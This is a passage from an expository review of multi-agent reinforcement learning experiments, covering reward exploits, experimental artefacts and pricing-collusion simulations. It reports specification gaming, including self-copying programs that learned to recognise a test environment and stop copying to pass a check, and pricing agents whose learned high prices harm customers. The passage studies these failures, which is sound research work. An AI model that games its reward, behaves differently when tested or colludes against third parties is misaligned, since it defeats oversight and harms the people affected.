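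This table gives a possible fix to the reward and a possible fix to the simulated world for each exploit. Most of these fixes are hypothetical, and the last column lists what the researchers are known to have done.

| Exploit | Repair to the reward | Repair to the world | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming shields | Subtract points when a shield regrows | Switch off regrowth | A patch of unknown kind |
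| Leaving the battlefield | Penalise leaving | Stop the built-in program from taking over | World |
| Collusion in PAIRED | Penalise unequal forces | Apply the same forces to both learners | None reported |
| Jumping by collision fault | Ignore height gained after a self-collision | Correct the collision code | World |
| Eating the young | Penalise eating offspring | Charge parents for the energy in a newborn | None reported |

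Dharna and colleagues classify their anecdotes partly by how the researchers fixed the problem. They count leaving the battlefield as a flaw in the environment, but say they would have called it reward hacking if the researchers had penalised it instead. They also count the early hide-and-seek exploit of running away forever as a flaw in the environment, because OpenAI changed both the reward and the world.

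In a Markov game, repairing the world changes the transitions $T$, and repairing the reward changes $R$. The two repairs are hard to separate because they can lead to the same behaviour. For example, a well-trained team will stay on the battlefield if there is a wall around it or if the penalty for leaving is large enough.

A penalty for leaving works only if it is large enough. Suppose a win is worth 200, a team that leaves wins half its battles, and a team of beginners that stays wins one in twenty. Leaving then earns 100 on average and staying earns 10, so a penalty below 90 would not stop the beginners from leaving. Preventing the takeover removes the need to choose a penalty, but changing the world can damage the task. Without regrowing shields, the agents would be playing a different game from StarCraft.

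It seems more useful to classify an exploit by what the designers intended. Regrowing shields are a normal part of StarCraft, and reappearing targets are a normal part of the boat race, so the error in both cases was in the reward. Nobody meant the built-in program to rescue a team that walked away, so that was an environment bug. It would still have been one if the researchers had dealt with it by adding a penalty. This test is hard to apply to situations the designers never imagined, because they often had no intention either way.

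Fixing the reward or the code may not stop the exploits for good. Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They scored almost ten times better than before without jumping, by toppling over and swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

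Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them.

Ofria then gave the test the same mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that skipped them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each family line and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

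### What case reports can establish

One example is enough to show that a failure is possible. A good case report also explains how the failure happens, and the explanation is more convincing if the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour disappeared. For example, after Sims corrected the physics, his creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. The explanation in the PAIRED account is weaker because nobody established how the adversary recognised the learners or reported a repair that worked.

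Case reports cannot show how often agents exploit a flaw, because nobody knows how many projects they were drawn from. If the 26 stories in the newer collection came from 1,000 projects, 2.6 percent of projects produced one, but if they came from 100,000, only 0.026 percent did. The stories are also a biased sample. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" collection, and Dharna and colleagues asked for behaviour that had surprised researchers, especially if it might seem unsafe, which excluded agents that learned the task in the ordinary way.

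Other biases make exploits look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues point out that scientific papers usually present the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. Researchers often see an exploit as a nuisance irrelevant to their question, and they may think surprise is too subjective to report. A common exploit may not even surprise experienced researchers. Some exploits probably go unnoticed. If nobody had watched the StarCraft battles, a paper could have reported the rising reward as evidence of successful training.

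Both groups of collectors argue that the behaviour is common. Lehman and colleagues say that all experienced researchers in digital evolution know about it, and that their most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what they meant to select for and what they selected for. Dharna and colleagues write that most experienced developers expect a reward function to have loopholes, and they extend the claim to large models trained on internet text.

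The evidence in the two collections is partly the number and variety of their stories. The variety shows that exploits are not confined to one laboratory or one type of program, but a large field can produce dozens of stories even if each kind of failure is rare. The testimony of experienced researchers is also some evidence, since they have seen the runs in which nothing surprising happened as well. However, neither collection includes a measure of how widely other researchers share this view.

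Different learning methods have produced similar exploits. Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and they evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. Many years later, a reinforcement learning agent that could alter its own body grew very long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. This suggests that the exploit depends more on the task than on the learning method.

Another comparison by Dharna and colleagues is less persuasive. They cite a simulated six-legged robot that learned to walk on its elbows and a simulated humanoid that learned to slide on its hips, both with their feet off the ground, as a sign that such exploits are the norm. But both experiments used algorithms that searched for ways of moving with every possible amount of foot contact, including none, so the researchers had in effect asked for movement without feet, although they did not expect to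 get it.

Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often their programs surprise them, but did not carry out such a survey. It would give a rough estimate of how common these incidents are, but it would depend on people's memories and on what each of them finds surprising, and it would miss any exploit that nobody noticed. A more direct measurement would be to train agents many times in each of a fixed set of environments and have someone watch and classify every result, including the unsurprising ones.

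## Audits: when the surprise is the experimenter's mistake

Suppose two agents forage on a grid with 50 apples. They reach 40 of the apples at different times and split those evenly, but they reach the other 10 at the same moment. The program always moves agent 1 first, so agent 1 gets all 10 and finishes with 30 apples to agent 2's 20. The result is the same in every episode, and a researcher could easily report that agent 1 had learned to dominate and agent 2 to give way.

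One test is to pick the move order at random at every step. Each forager then has an even chance of getting each contested apple, and the foragers average 25 apples each. About a third of single episodes would still end with a gap of four apples or more, so the researcher needs to average over many episodes. Another test is to keep both trained policies but swap their labels, so that the program moves the other forager first. If the 30 apples still go to whichever forager has label 1, the program is causing the gap.

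However, swapping labels after training can miss the fault. If agent 2 never wins a contested apple, it may learn to walk towards other apples instead, and it will keep doing so after the swap. The hierarchy is then real behaviour that the agents learned from a bug. To discover this, the researcher would have to retrain both foragers from scratch with a random order.

### Who moves first and who gets the reward

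In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) found an ordering fault in a public version of Cleanup, one of the sequential social dilemmas. Agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody cleans the river. They clean it by firing a beam that travels up to five squares and stops at the first dirty square it hits.

In their example, two agents fire at the same step, and one dirty square lies behind another. Only one agent's beam can reach the farther square, and it stops at the nearer square if that one is still dirty. If the other agent's beam is processed first, it cleans the nearer square, and the second beam passes over it to clean the farther one. If the agents swap labels but stay where they are, the order reverses and the farther square stays dirty.

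The programmers had dealt with part of the problem by having the code pick a random winner when two agents tried to enter the same square. But the code always fired the beams in the same order, and nobody noticed for years. Terry and colleagues did not measure how much the fixed order affected what agents learn. The bug is a reason to recheck results from that code, but it doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

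*PettingZoo: Gym for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of mistake to the model researchers usually use for these games, in which all the agents act at the same instant. A program normally updates the agents one at a time, so the second agent acts on an observation that the first agent's move has already made out of date. PettingZoo, the library of multi-agent environments that the paper introduces, makes the agents take turns and gives each one a fresh observation before it acts. This fixes the outdated information but not the unfairness. If agent 1 always went first, it would still get a contested apple, although agent 2 would see that the apple was gone before choosing its action.

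Terry and colleagues also examined Pursuit, in which eight agents chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a grid. Each pursuer that helps to surround an evader earns a reward of 5. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures, so pursuers could surround an evader and earn nothing because it moved before the check. Luck therefore affected the reward, which made it harder for the pursuers to learn which moves had been good.

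Terry and colleagues removed this element of luck by swapping two lines of code. The average total reward rose by 22 percent with a form of deep Q-learning and by 16 percent with proximal policy optimisation. They trained the Q-learners four times with each version, and the repaired version did better in all four paired comparisons. A repair that made no difference would produce that result by chance one time in 16.

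Part of the increase may come from easier scoring. Checking for captures before the evaders move gives them no chance to escape, so the same policy could earn more under the new rule. Terry and colleagues do not say whether they scored both groups of agents under the same rule. Running each trained team under both rules would show how much the learning had improved.

### Winning StarCraft battles blind

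The StarCraft benchmark whose agents farmed enemy shields had another flaw, which made ordinary victories misleading. By 2022, the best algorithms were winning nearly every battle on most of its maps. Winning seemed to require each unit to watch the enemy and respond to its teammates. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this in *SMACv2* by training teams that could not see any other units. Samvelyan, from the original benchmark team, co-wrote the paper.

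Each unit in these teams received only its own ID and the number of steps that had passed. On some maps, the blind teams won as often as teams with normal sight. On others they did much worse but still won many battles. The researchers tried two leading algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, and at least one of them succeeded on all but four of the benchmark's 14 maps.

Blind teams could win because every battle on a map began with the same units in nearly the same places, and little happened by chance afterwards, so a fixed sequence of actions was often enough. That sequence might include teamwork, such as every unit firing at the same enemy. A victory therefore showed that training had found a good sequence, but not that the units were responding to one another.

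The teams still had some information about where the enemy was. At each step, the game gave every unit a list of the actions it could take, and an attack appeared on the list only if the target was within range.

Another test suggested that the units needed little information. Ellis and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict a team's future reward and trained new networks to reproduce those predictions without information about the units. For most of an episode, the typical error was 5 to 10 percent of the average prediction, so time alone was a good predictor of how a battle would go.

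The new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions for each battle and gives each unit type its own sight and attack ranges. Blind teams did not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Teams with normal sight had roughly even win rates against armies of equal size but won very few battles when outnumbered, especially when 20 units faced 23.

The blind teams' failure shows that units now have to look around them, but each unit might still be reacting only to the enemy. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version, in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to keep seeing it. Every other unit has a fixed probability $p$ of seeing that enemy when the enemy is within range. If $p$ is 0, the other units have to work out where the enemy is from what their teammate does.

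At first, changing $p$ from 1 to 0 made little difference. The researchers blamed the list of available actions, because a unit could favour attacking and rely on the list to rule out enemies that were too far away. They removed the list and gave the learning team six units against five. Teams then came close to solving some of the maps with $p$ at 1, but struggled with $p$ at 0. The list had hidden the effect of not sharing information by giving teams with $p$ at 0 extra information.

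### Messages that nobody uses

Some researchers give agents a channel for sending symbols and look for signs that they have invented a language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examines how much such languages resemble human ones. In its game, one agent, A-bot, sees an object such as a purple solid square. Colour, style and shape each have four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent, Q-bot, cannot see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as its colour and shape. Q-bot asks two questions and A-bot answers them, and each question or answer is a single symbol. Both agents earn 1 if Q-bot is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

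When both agents had 64 symbols, they did almost perfectly on the objects used in training, but A-bot mostly ignored the questions. Its two answers allowed 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, enough to give every object its own codes, which Q-bot learned to recognise. On objects left out of training, the agents succeeded only 25.6 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing both attributes at random.

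Kottur and colleagues then gave A-bot 12 symbols, one for each value of each attribute. It still did not use them as words, since the meaning of its second symbol depended on its first, and Q-bot put its whole request into the first question. Finally, they cut A-bot to four symbols and erased its memory after each answer. A-bot could no longer tell the first question from the second, so its symbols had to mean the same thing in both answers. Q-bot now asked about one attribute at a time, and A-bot replied with its value. A language with separate, reusable words appeared only after the researchers blocked the easier codes, so success at the task alone is poor evidence that agents have developed such a language.

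Q-bot did at least need A-bot's messages. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found messages that carried information but had almost no effect on the agent that received them. In their games, two agents see a new table of random rewards each round, send each other one symbol, and then choose their actions at the same time. The researchers measured how closely an agent's message matched its own next action:

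$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is the share of rounds in which the agent sends message $m$ and takes action $a$. This measure, called speaker consistency, is 0 if messages and actions are unrelated, and about 0.69 if two equally common actions each have their own message.

In games with two actions, the trained agents scored 0.20, so their messages carried some information about what they were about to do. This could suggest that they were announcing their plans. Lowe and colleagues call this link between an agent's messages and its actions positive signalling, and distinguish it from positive listening, in which a message changes what the receiver does.

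They first tested for listening by changing a message while keeping everything else in the round the same, and checking whether the receiver chose a different action. The receivers ignored the messages almost entirely. The measured influence was within 2 percent of its lowest possible value in 89 percent of games with two actions and in 99.9 percent of games with eight.

For the second test, the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol throughout training. No agent could then benefit from the message a sender chose. Speaker consistency was still 0.20, so the match between messages and actions must have developed for some reason other than its usefulness.

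This happened because each agent used the same layers to choose its action and its message. These layers learned to sort situations by the action each one called for, so even an untrained message output tended to produce different symbols for different actions. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.03. The messages were of little use to the receivers anyway, because the receivers could predict the other agent's action about as well from the table of rewards.

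Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common. They also describe a measure that can miss real listening. It measures how well one agent's messages match the other agent's actions, averaged over all games. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 always makes the best reply. Because the rewards are random, the best reply to the same message varies between the two actions. On average, agent 2 chooses each action equally often whatever the message, so the measure is zero even though agent 2 listens every time.

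*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, adopts the distinction between signalling and listening, but researchers have since disagreed about how strictly to define listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) describes positive listening as a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024) loosens the definition, so that an agent counts as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. Such an agent might behave the same after the message is changed, so changing the message could not rule out this kind of listening.

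### The bots with "their own language"

Facebook researchers trained two chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, first by imitating human conversations and then by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the items the chatbots obtained, not on proper English, and their sentences drifted into strings of repeated English words. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English. In 2017, news reports claimed instead that Facebook had shut the chatbots down because they had invented their own language.

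This was a fairly ordinary case of a misspecified reward. The published exchanges did not show whether the strange sentences carried any information between the bots. A repeated word might have stood for a quantity, or the repetition might have been a by-product of training, like the messages in Lowe and colleagues' games. One could test this by giving a bot sentences from a different negotiation. If it made the same offers, the sentences were having no effect.

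Researchers now sometimes ask models directly to invent a language. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), they instruct a model that handles images and text to invent a language and use it to describe a target. A second model, which either receives the first model's language or invents its own version, has to identify the target from the description. If the second model did equally well in both conditions, the descriptions would probably be understandable without the first model's vocabulary, perhaps because they still resembled ordinary language.

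### Clocks, seeds and settings

An experiment can also mislead when the code does what the researcher intended. Suppose foragers start with 60 berries and eat them faster than they regrow, so the stock falls by one berry per step. After a 50-step episode, ten berries remain and the foragers seem to be managing their food well. In a 200-step episode, they would run out after 60 steps.

The way the program handles the end of an episode can also change what agents learn. Suppose a forager earns 1 per step in a world that is meant to continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. For convenience, the researcher stops each episode after 50 steps, and the program treats this as the end of all future reward. A Q-learner that cannot see the clock meets this false ending once every 50 steps, so its estimate $V$ settles where

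$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \frac{49}{50} \times V$$

which gives about 34. The forager now values the future at about a third of what it should, and may strip a bush that it would otherwise have left to regrow. A researcher might call the forager greedy when the cause is how the program treats the time limit. The program could avoid this by continuing to count the estimated value of the next state when it stops an episode early.

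Chance also affects the result. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting values and its exploratory moves. Suppose a hierarchy develops with 30 percent of seeds. A laboratory that trained its agents with only one seed would have a 30 percent chance of seeing a hierarchy and might report it as the normal outcome. With three seeds, the laboratory would still have a 34 percent chance of never seeing one.

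In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019), Cogswell, Lu and colleagues found this kind of weakness in Kottur and colleagues' experiment. The original paper did not report how much results varied between training runs or between sets of test objects, and the variation turned out to be significant. Cogswell and colleagues, who included two of the original researchers, ran 16 trials for each result, combining four seeds with four ways of dividing the objects.

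They also found the test too easy. An agent might have one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled". It could combine them to describe a filled red triangle it had never seen, without a separate word for red. The new test therefore kept every object with certain pairs of attributes, such as red and solid, out of training, and agents found it much harder.

Tuning settings such as the learning rate can make one method look better than another. Suppose two methods both win half their battles on average, but their measured win rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a researcher tries 20 settings of one method and keeps the best result, that result will average about 59 percent, even if the settings make no difference. The other method, tried once, will average 50 percent. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds would remove most of this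 apparent advantage.

Stopping training too early can hide an improvement. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally did better than MAPPO on the new StarCraft maps, but MAPPO was still improving on several of them when training ended after 10 million steps. They acknowledge that it might have overtaken QMIX with more computing power.

Training settings can also affect which behaviour appears. Jordan Terry's doctoral dissertation (2023) describes a search through 12 multi-agent systems that found more than a hundred emergent behaviours, most of them unknown to the systems' builders. It includes tables that match behaviours to settings. A researcher who used only one setting could easily mistake one of several possible behaviours for the natural result of the game.

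### Checks that separate an artefact from a finding

Each of these faults calls for a different check:

| Suspected problem | Check | Result that suggests an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Move order | Retrain with a random order | The advantage disappears |
| Scoring | Score the same policies under both rules | The reward changes but the behaviour does not |
| Memorised routine | Train a team that sees only the clock | It wins as often as before |
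| Unused messages | Substitute messages from other games | The receivers act as before |
| Time limit | Run longer episodes | The behaviour changes near the old limit |
| Chance | Use new seeds and new test cases | The effect appears in only a few runs |
| Tuning | Tune both methods equally, then rerun them | The lead shrinks |

Rescoring policies and substituting messages need no new training, so it makes sense to try them first. Lowe and colleagues warn against blanking out the messages, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. Substituting messages from other games at least gives the network the kind of input it is used to.

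Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks where possible, because a flaw in how one benchmark works can affect all its maps. They cite a survey which found that most multi-agent learning papers at leading conferences used only one benchmark and relied on its different maps for variety.

Researchers should also report the versions of an experiment they rejected. In the 2026 experiment with invented languages, the researchers tried different ways of arranging the prompt but reported results only for a version with several turns, which had consistently worked better. This is a reasonable way to get a good result, but it doesn't show how easily the models communicate under other arrangements. Disputes over whether pricing programs learn to collude raise similar questions about settings and training time.

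## Pricing simulations: do simple learners collude?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple learning programs set prices against each other. Both learned to charge well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Economists call this tacit collusion, and competition law may not cover it because the law mostly targets explicit agreements between rivals. Few toy results have had as much scrutiny as this one, which other researchers have criticized, rerun and compared with real markets.

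### Two sellers and a table

Each firm sells one product, which costs 1 to make. In every period, both firms choose a price at the same moment from a list of 15, running from 1.43 to 1.97. Firm $i$ then sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of potential customers who buy from firm $i$, and the 1 in the denominator stands for those who buy nothing. The firm's reward is its own profit, $(p_i - 1)q_i$.

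In the competitive outcome, each firm charges the price that maximizes its own profit given the other's price, so both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 from each, which is 51 percent more. Each period on its own is a Prisoner's Dilemma because, when both charge 1.93, either firm can raise its own profit to 0.368 by cutting its price to 1.47, which leaves the other with 0.118.

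Both firms use Q-learning, as the foragers did. A firm's table has an entry $Q(s,p)$ for every price $p$ and every state $s$, where the state is the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 225 states and 3,375 entries. After charging $p$ in state $s$, earning a profit of $\pi$ and arriving in state $s'$, the program updates that one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

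In the main experiment, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the discount factor $\delta$ is 0.95. Because the state includes the rival's last price, a program can learn to respond to a price cut. The probability that it picks its price at random starts at 100 percent and falls to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and below 2 percent after a million.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. They treated learning as finished when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, after between 400,000 and several million periods depending on how fast exploration faded. The researchers measured the result by

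$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The average was 85 percent in the main experiment and between 70 and 90 percent for other learning rates and speeds of exploration. With three firms it fell to 64 percent and with four to 56 percent.

Prices rose less than these percentages suggest, because profit changes little near its peak. When both firms charge 1.78, a price they often settle on, they get 87 percent of the extra profit with 68 percent of the price increase.

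Neither reward is misspecified, because each owner wants profit and each program is rewarded with its owner's profit. The harm falls on customers, who appear in neither reward. The sales formula implies that the share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from 6 percent at the competitive price to 17 percent when both firms charge 1.78. The rest pay about a fifth more. This is a failure of interaction, like the stripped berry bushes, except that the foragers harmed themselves and the firms gain.

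### The forced undercut

High prices alone do not prove collusion in the sense that Calvano and colleagues use. They require a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason to keep its price up. A firm that simply hasn't discovered that a lower price would pay is making a mistake. (Usage varies: *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any prices above the competitive level.)

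To test whether the firms punished price cuts, the researchers waited until learning had finished, then forced one firm to cut its price for a single period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. Both firms then went back to following their tables. When prices started at 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both firms then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to their starting levels within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the firm that undercut earned less overall than it would have by leaving its price alone.

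Two other findings supported the same conclusion. Programs that gave little weight to the future, or that could not remember past prices, earned only modest extra profits, as expected if the threat of later punishment normally kept prices up. And after a small forced price cut, both firms charged even less than the forced price before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system merely returning to its resting point would not overshoot like this.

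### Did the programs stop learning too soon?

Other researchers suspected that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) showed that imperfect exploration could explain why programs that operate batteries for profit quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) offer further evidence in *Collusion by mistake* and suggest that more sophisticated programs might compete harder. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude.

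This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, whose programs tended to earn the most when exploration was extensive. The results may differ because "more exploration" can mean either a longer random phase or one that never ends. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) tried both in *Artificial Collusion*. When exploration faded very quickly, 1 percent of their runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, compared with 55 percent when it faded very slowly. When the programs never stopped choosing 10 percent of their prices at random, collusion fell substantially.

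Den Boer and colleagues reduced the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. A strategy only has to specify a price for each of four states, which gives 16 strategies per firm and 256 pairs, few enough to check them all. They found three equilibria. In the first, both firms always charge the low price. In the second, both play "grim trigger", charging the high price until either firm charges the low one and then staying low forever. In the third, both play "win-stay, lose-shift", charging the high price after any period in which their prices matched and the low price otherwise. The last two involve punishment, so they count as collusive.

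Out of 1,000 runs, 41 percent ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent in grim trigger and 3.6 percent in permanent low prices. The other 53 percent did not reach an equilibrium. Both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so at least 30 percentage points of that came from pairs of firms that were not in a collusive equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the programs do not systematically learn to collude. That conclusion is fair, but 41 percent is a large share for one pair of strategies out of 256, found by trial and error. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which compares Q-learners with human price-setters, also finds that the most successful programs learn win-stay, lose-shift. Some programs do learn a strategy that punishes undercutting, at least in very simple markets.

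Another objection is that the collusion comes too late to benefit the firms' owners much. The programs price almost entirely at random during the first 165 periods, and with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after that makes up less than 0.1 percent of its total discounted profit. This discount factor is arguably too low for a real firm that changes its price hourly, since it implies valuing tomorrow's profit at 29 percent of today's. But raising the factor did not solve the problem, because collusive equilibria disappeared from the two-price market as it approached 1.

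Owners might also prefer a different program. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a standard method that gradually shifts towards prices that have earned more. They used the 15-price market, a discount factor of 0.9999 and a version of $\Delta$ that counts all discounted profit from the start. A firm facing a Q-learner scored 0.49 if it also used Q-learning and 0.62 if it used Exp3, which cut the rival's score to 0.26. The original result thus depends on two owners choosing the same inferior program, with the same settings, at the same time. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* remarks that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

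### One entry at a time

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced high prices to the way Q-learning updates its table. When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 and updates only its entry for 1.78. Neither updates its entry for 1.60, although a firm charging that price against the rival's 1.78 would have earned 0.355. They also tried programs that update the entry for every price after each period, using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. Den Boer and colleagues report that prices then became competitive.

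A real firm could not do this so easily, because it never sees what it would have sold at another price and would need a model of demand to estimate it. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the programs in this experiment also had no memory of past prices. They could not have punished a rival for cutting its price, so something else must have caused their high prices under ordinary updating.

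The original team, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accept that programs sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, call this spurious collusion, and ask how it depends on exploration. In an earlier version, they had argued that the programs of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes explore mechanically rather than at random. A program explores mechanically if every entry in its table starts out far too high. Each price it tries then turns out worse than its entry predicted, so the program moves on to another without any random choices. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

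The distinction is reasonable, and it also affects the 2020 paper. In one robustness check, Calvano and colleagues gave the programs very high starting values and switched off random exploration, and reported that the programs learned to collude almost perfectly. By the later standard, that result would need a separate check for punishment.

### Punishment or just a way back?

Calvano and colleagues based their case for genuine collusion largely on the forced undercut. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that passes this test without being an equilibrium. In their two-price market, both firms charge the low price only in the period after firm A undercuts firm B. If a researcher forces A to undercut once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A loses money, and the price war looks like punishment. But A never reacts when B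 undercuts, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Forcing B to undercut as well would have revealed this.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined the 15-price market itself. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off learning and studied the tables. They reproduced the original findings. On average, prices settled 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The rival nearly always cut its price in response to a forced undercut, and the undercut lost money in 92 percent of pairs.

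They then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to their old level. Epivent and Lambin had already reported price wars after price increases in the same market.

The tables explain why little can be inferred from the return of prices. With learning off, the last pair of prices determines the next pair, so a researcher can start from each of the 225 states and follow the path. In 89 percent of the pairs of programs, every path led to the same resting point or cycle, so prices would return after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same thing in 2020, with all paths leading back in 92 percent of their sessions, but they took it as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation. Tables filled with random numbers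 also brought prices back 70 percent of the time, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained tables.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a rule that punishes any departure from the usual price, upwards or downwards, could still deter undercutting. Their calculation of what a firm could gain is therefore stronger evidence against collusion. With its rival's table frozen, a firm following the best possible plan would have increased its discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both firms were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Undercutting once loses money if the firm then goes back to its old table, but it is usually profitable if the firm chooses each later price to suit the rival's table.

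This appears to clash with the 2020 paper, which reported that about half the sessions ended in equilibrium and that firms lost only 0.2 percent on average by not playing the best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier check covered only a single change of price followed by a return to the old table. The 2020 paper's description fits this reading, because it mentions solving a system of linear equations, and finding the best full plan is not a linear problem. The newer programs also trained for a fixed two million steps instead of until they settled. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, a firm could still gain 10.4 percent by playing the best response, but five is a small sample.

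High prices also depend on the particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs and stopped them from learning, prices fell to 13 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When Calvano and colleagues had earlier given programs new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

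Every rerun of this market with the original kind of learner has reproduced the high prices. The claim that punishment sustains them holds only in a weak form, since a single naive undercut loses money but a better-planned one would not. The high prices therefore persist partly because learning stalls. A Q-learner facing a partner with a fixed strategy would eventually find the better plan if it explored enough, because its environment would not be changing. Here both programs stop exploring at about the same time, and neither finds it.

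Learning can stall much earlier if the task is larger. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expanded the list from 15 prices to 200 without training for longer, the average price fell to about 1.58. Den Boer and colleagues had calculated that 1.58 is the best price on the original list against a rival that chooses at random. The programs with 200 prices may have learned little more than how to respond to the random rival they faced early in training. In the 2020 experiment, where programs trained until their behaviour settled, a list of 100 prices still produced 70 percent of the extra profit.

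### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, which let economists look for the same effect in a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used detailed records of station prices. They had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

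A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its margins were about to rise anyway. The economists therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect local conditions.

A 2020 version of the study estimated that adopting pricing software raised margins by about 9 percent on average, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption. Better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without competitors, so this pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

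The study cannot show how it did so. The economists did not see the software, so they could not tell whether it learned by trial and error, whether it punished price cuts, or whether competing stations had the same supplier. The programs might have been learning during the year's delay, but staff could also have been adjusting the settings.

The stations were very unlikely to be repeating the 2020 simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) considers a market where prices change about once an hour. At that rate, the million or so periods that the simulated programs needed would take 114 years. After one year, a program from the main experiment would still be choosing 97 percent of its prices at random. The same paper reports that more advanced algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*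 finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

Software could raise prices without any learned punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that installing a pricing algorithm is a form of commitment. Suppose one firm in the simulated market installs a program that always charges 1.78. The other firm's best reply is to charge about 1.61, well above the competitive price of 1.47. The committed firm earns 0.230, slightly more than the 0.223 it would earn at competitive prices, without threatening its rival. The petrol data alone cannot distinguish this explanation from learned collusion.

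### Language models as price-setters

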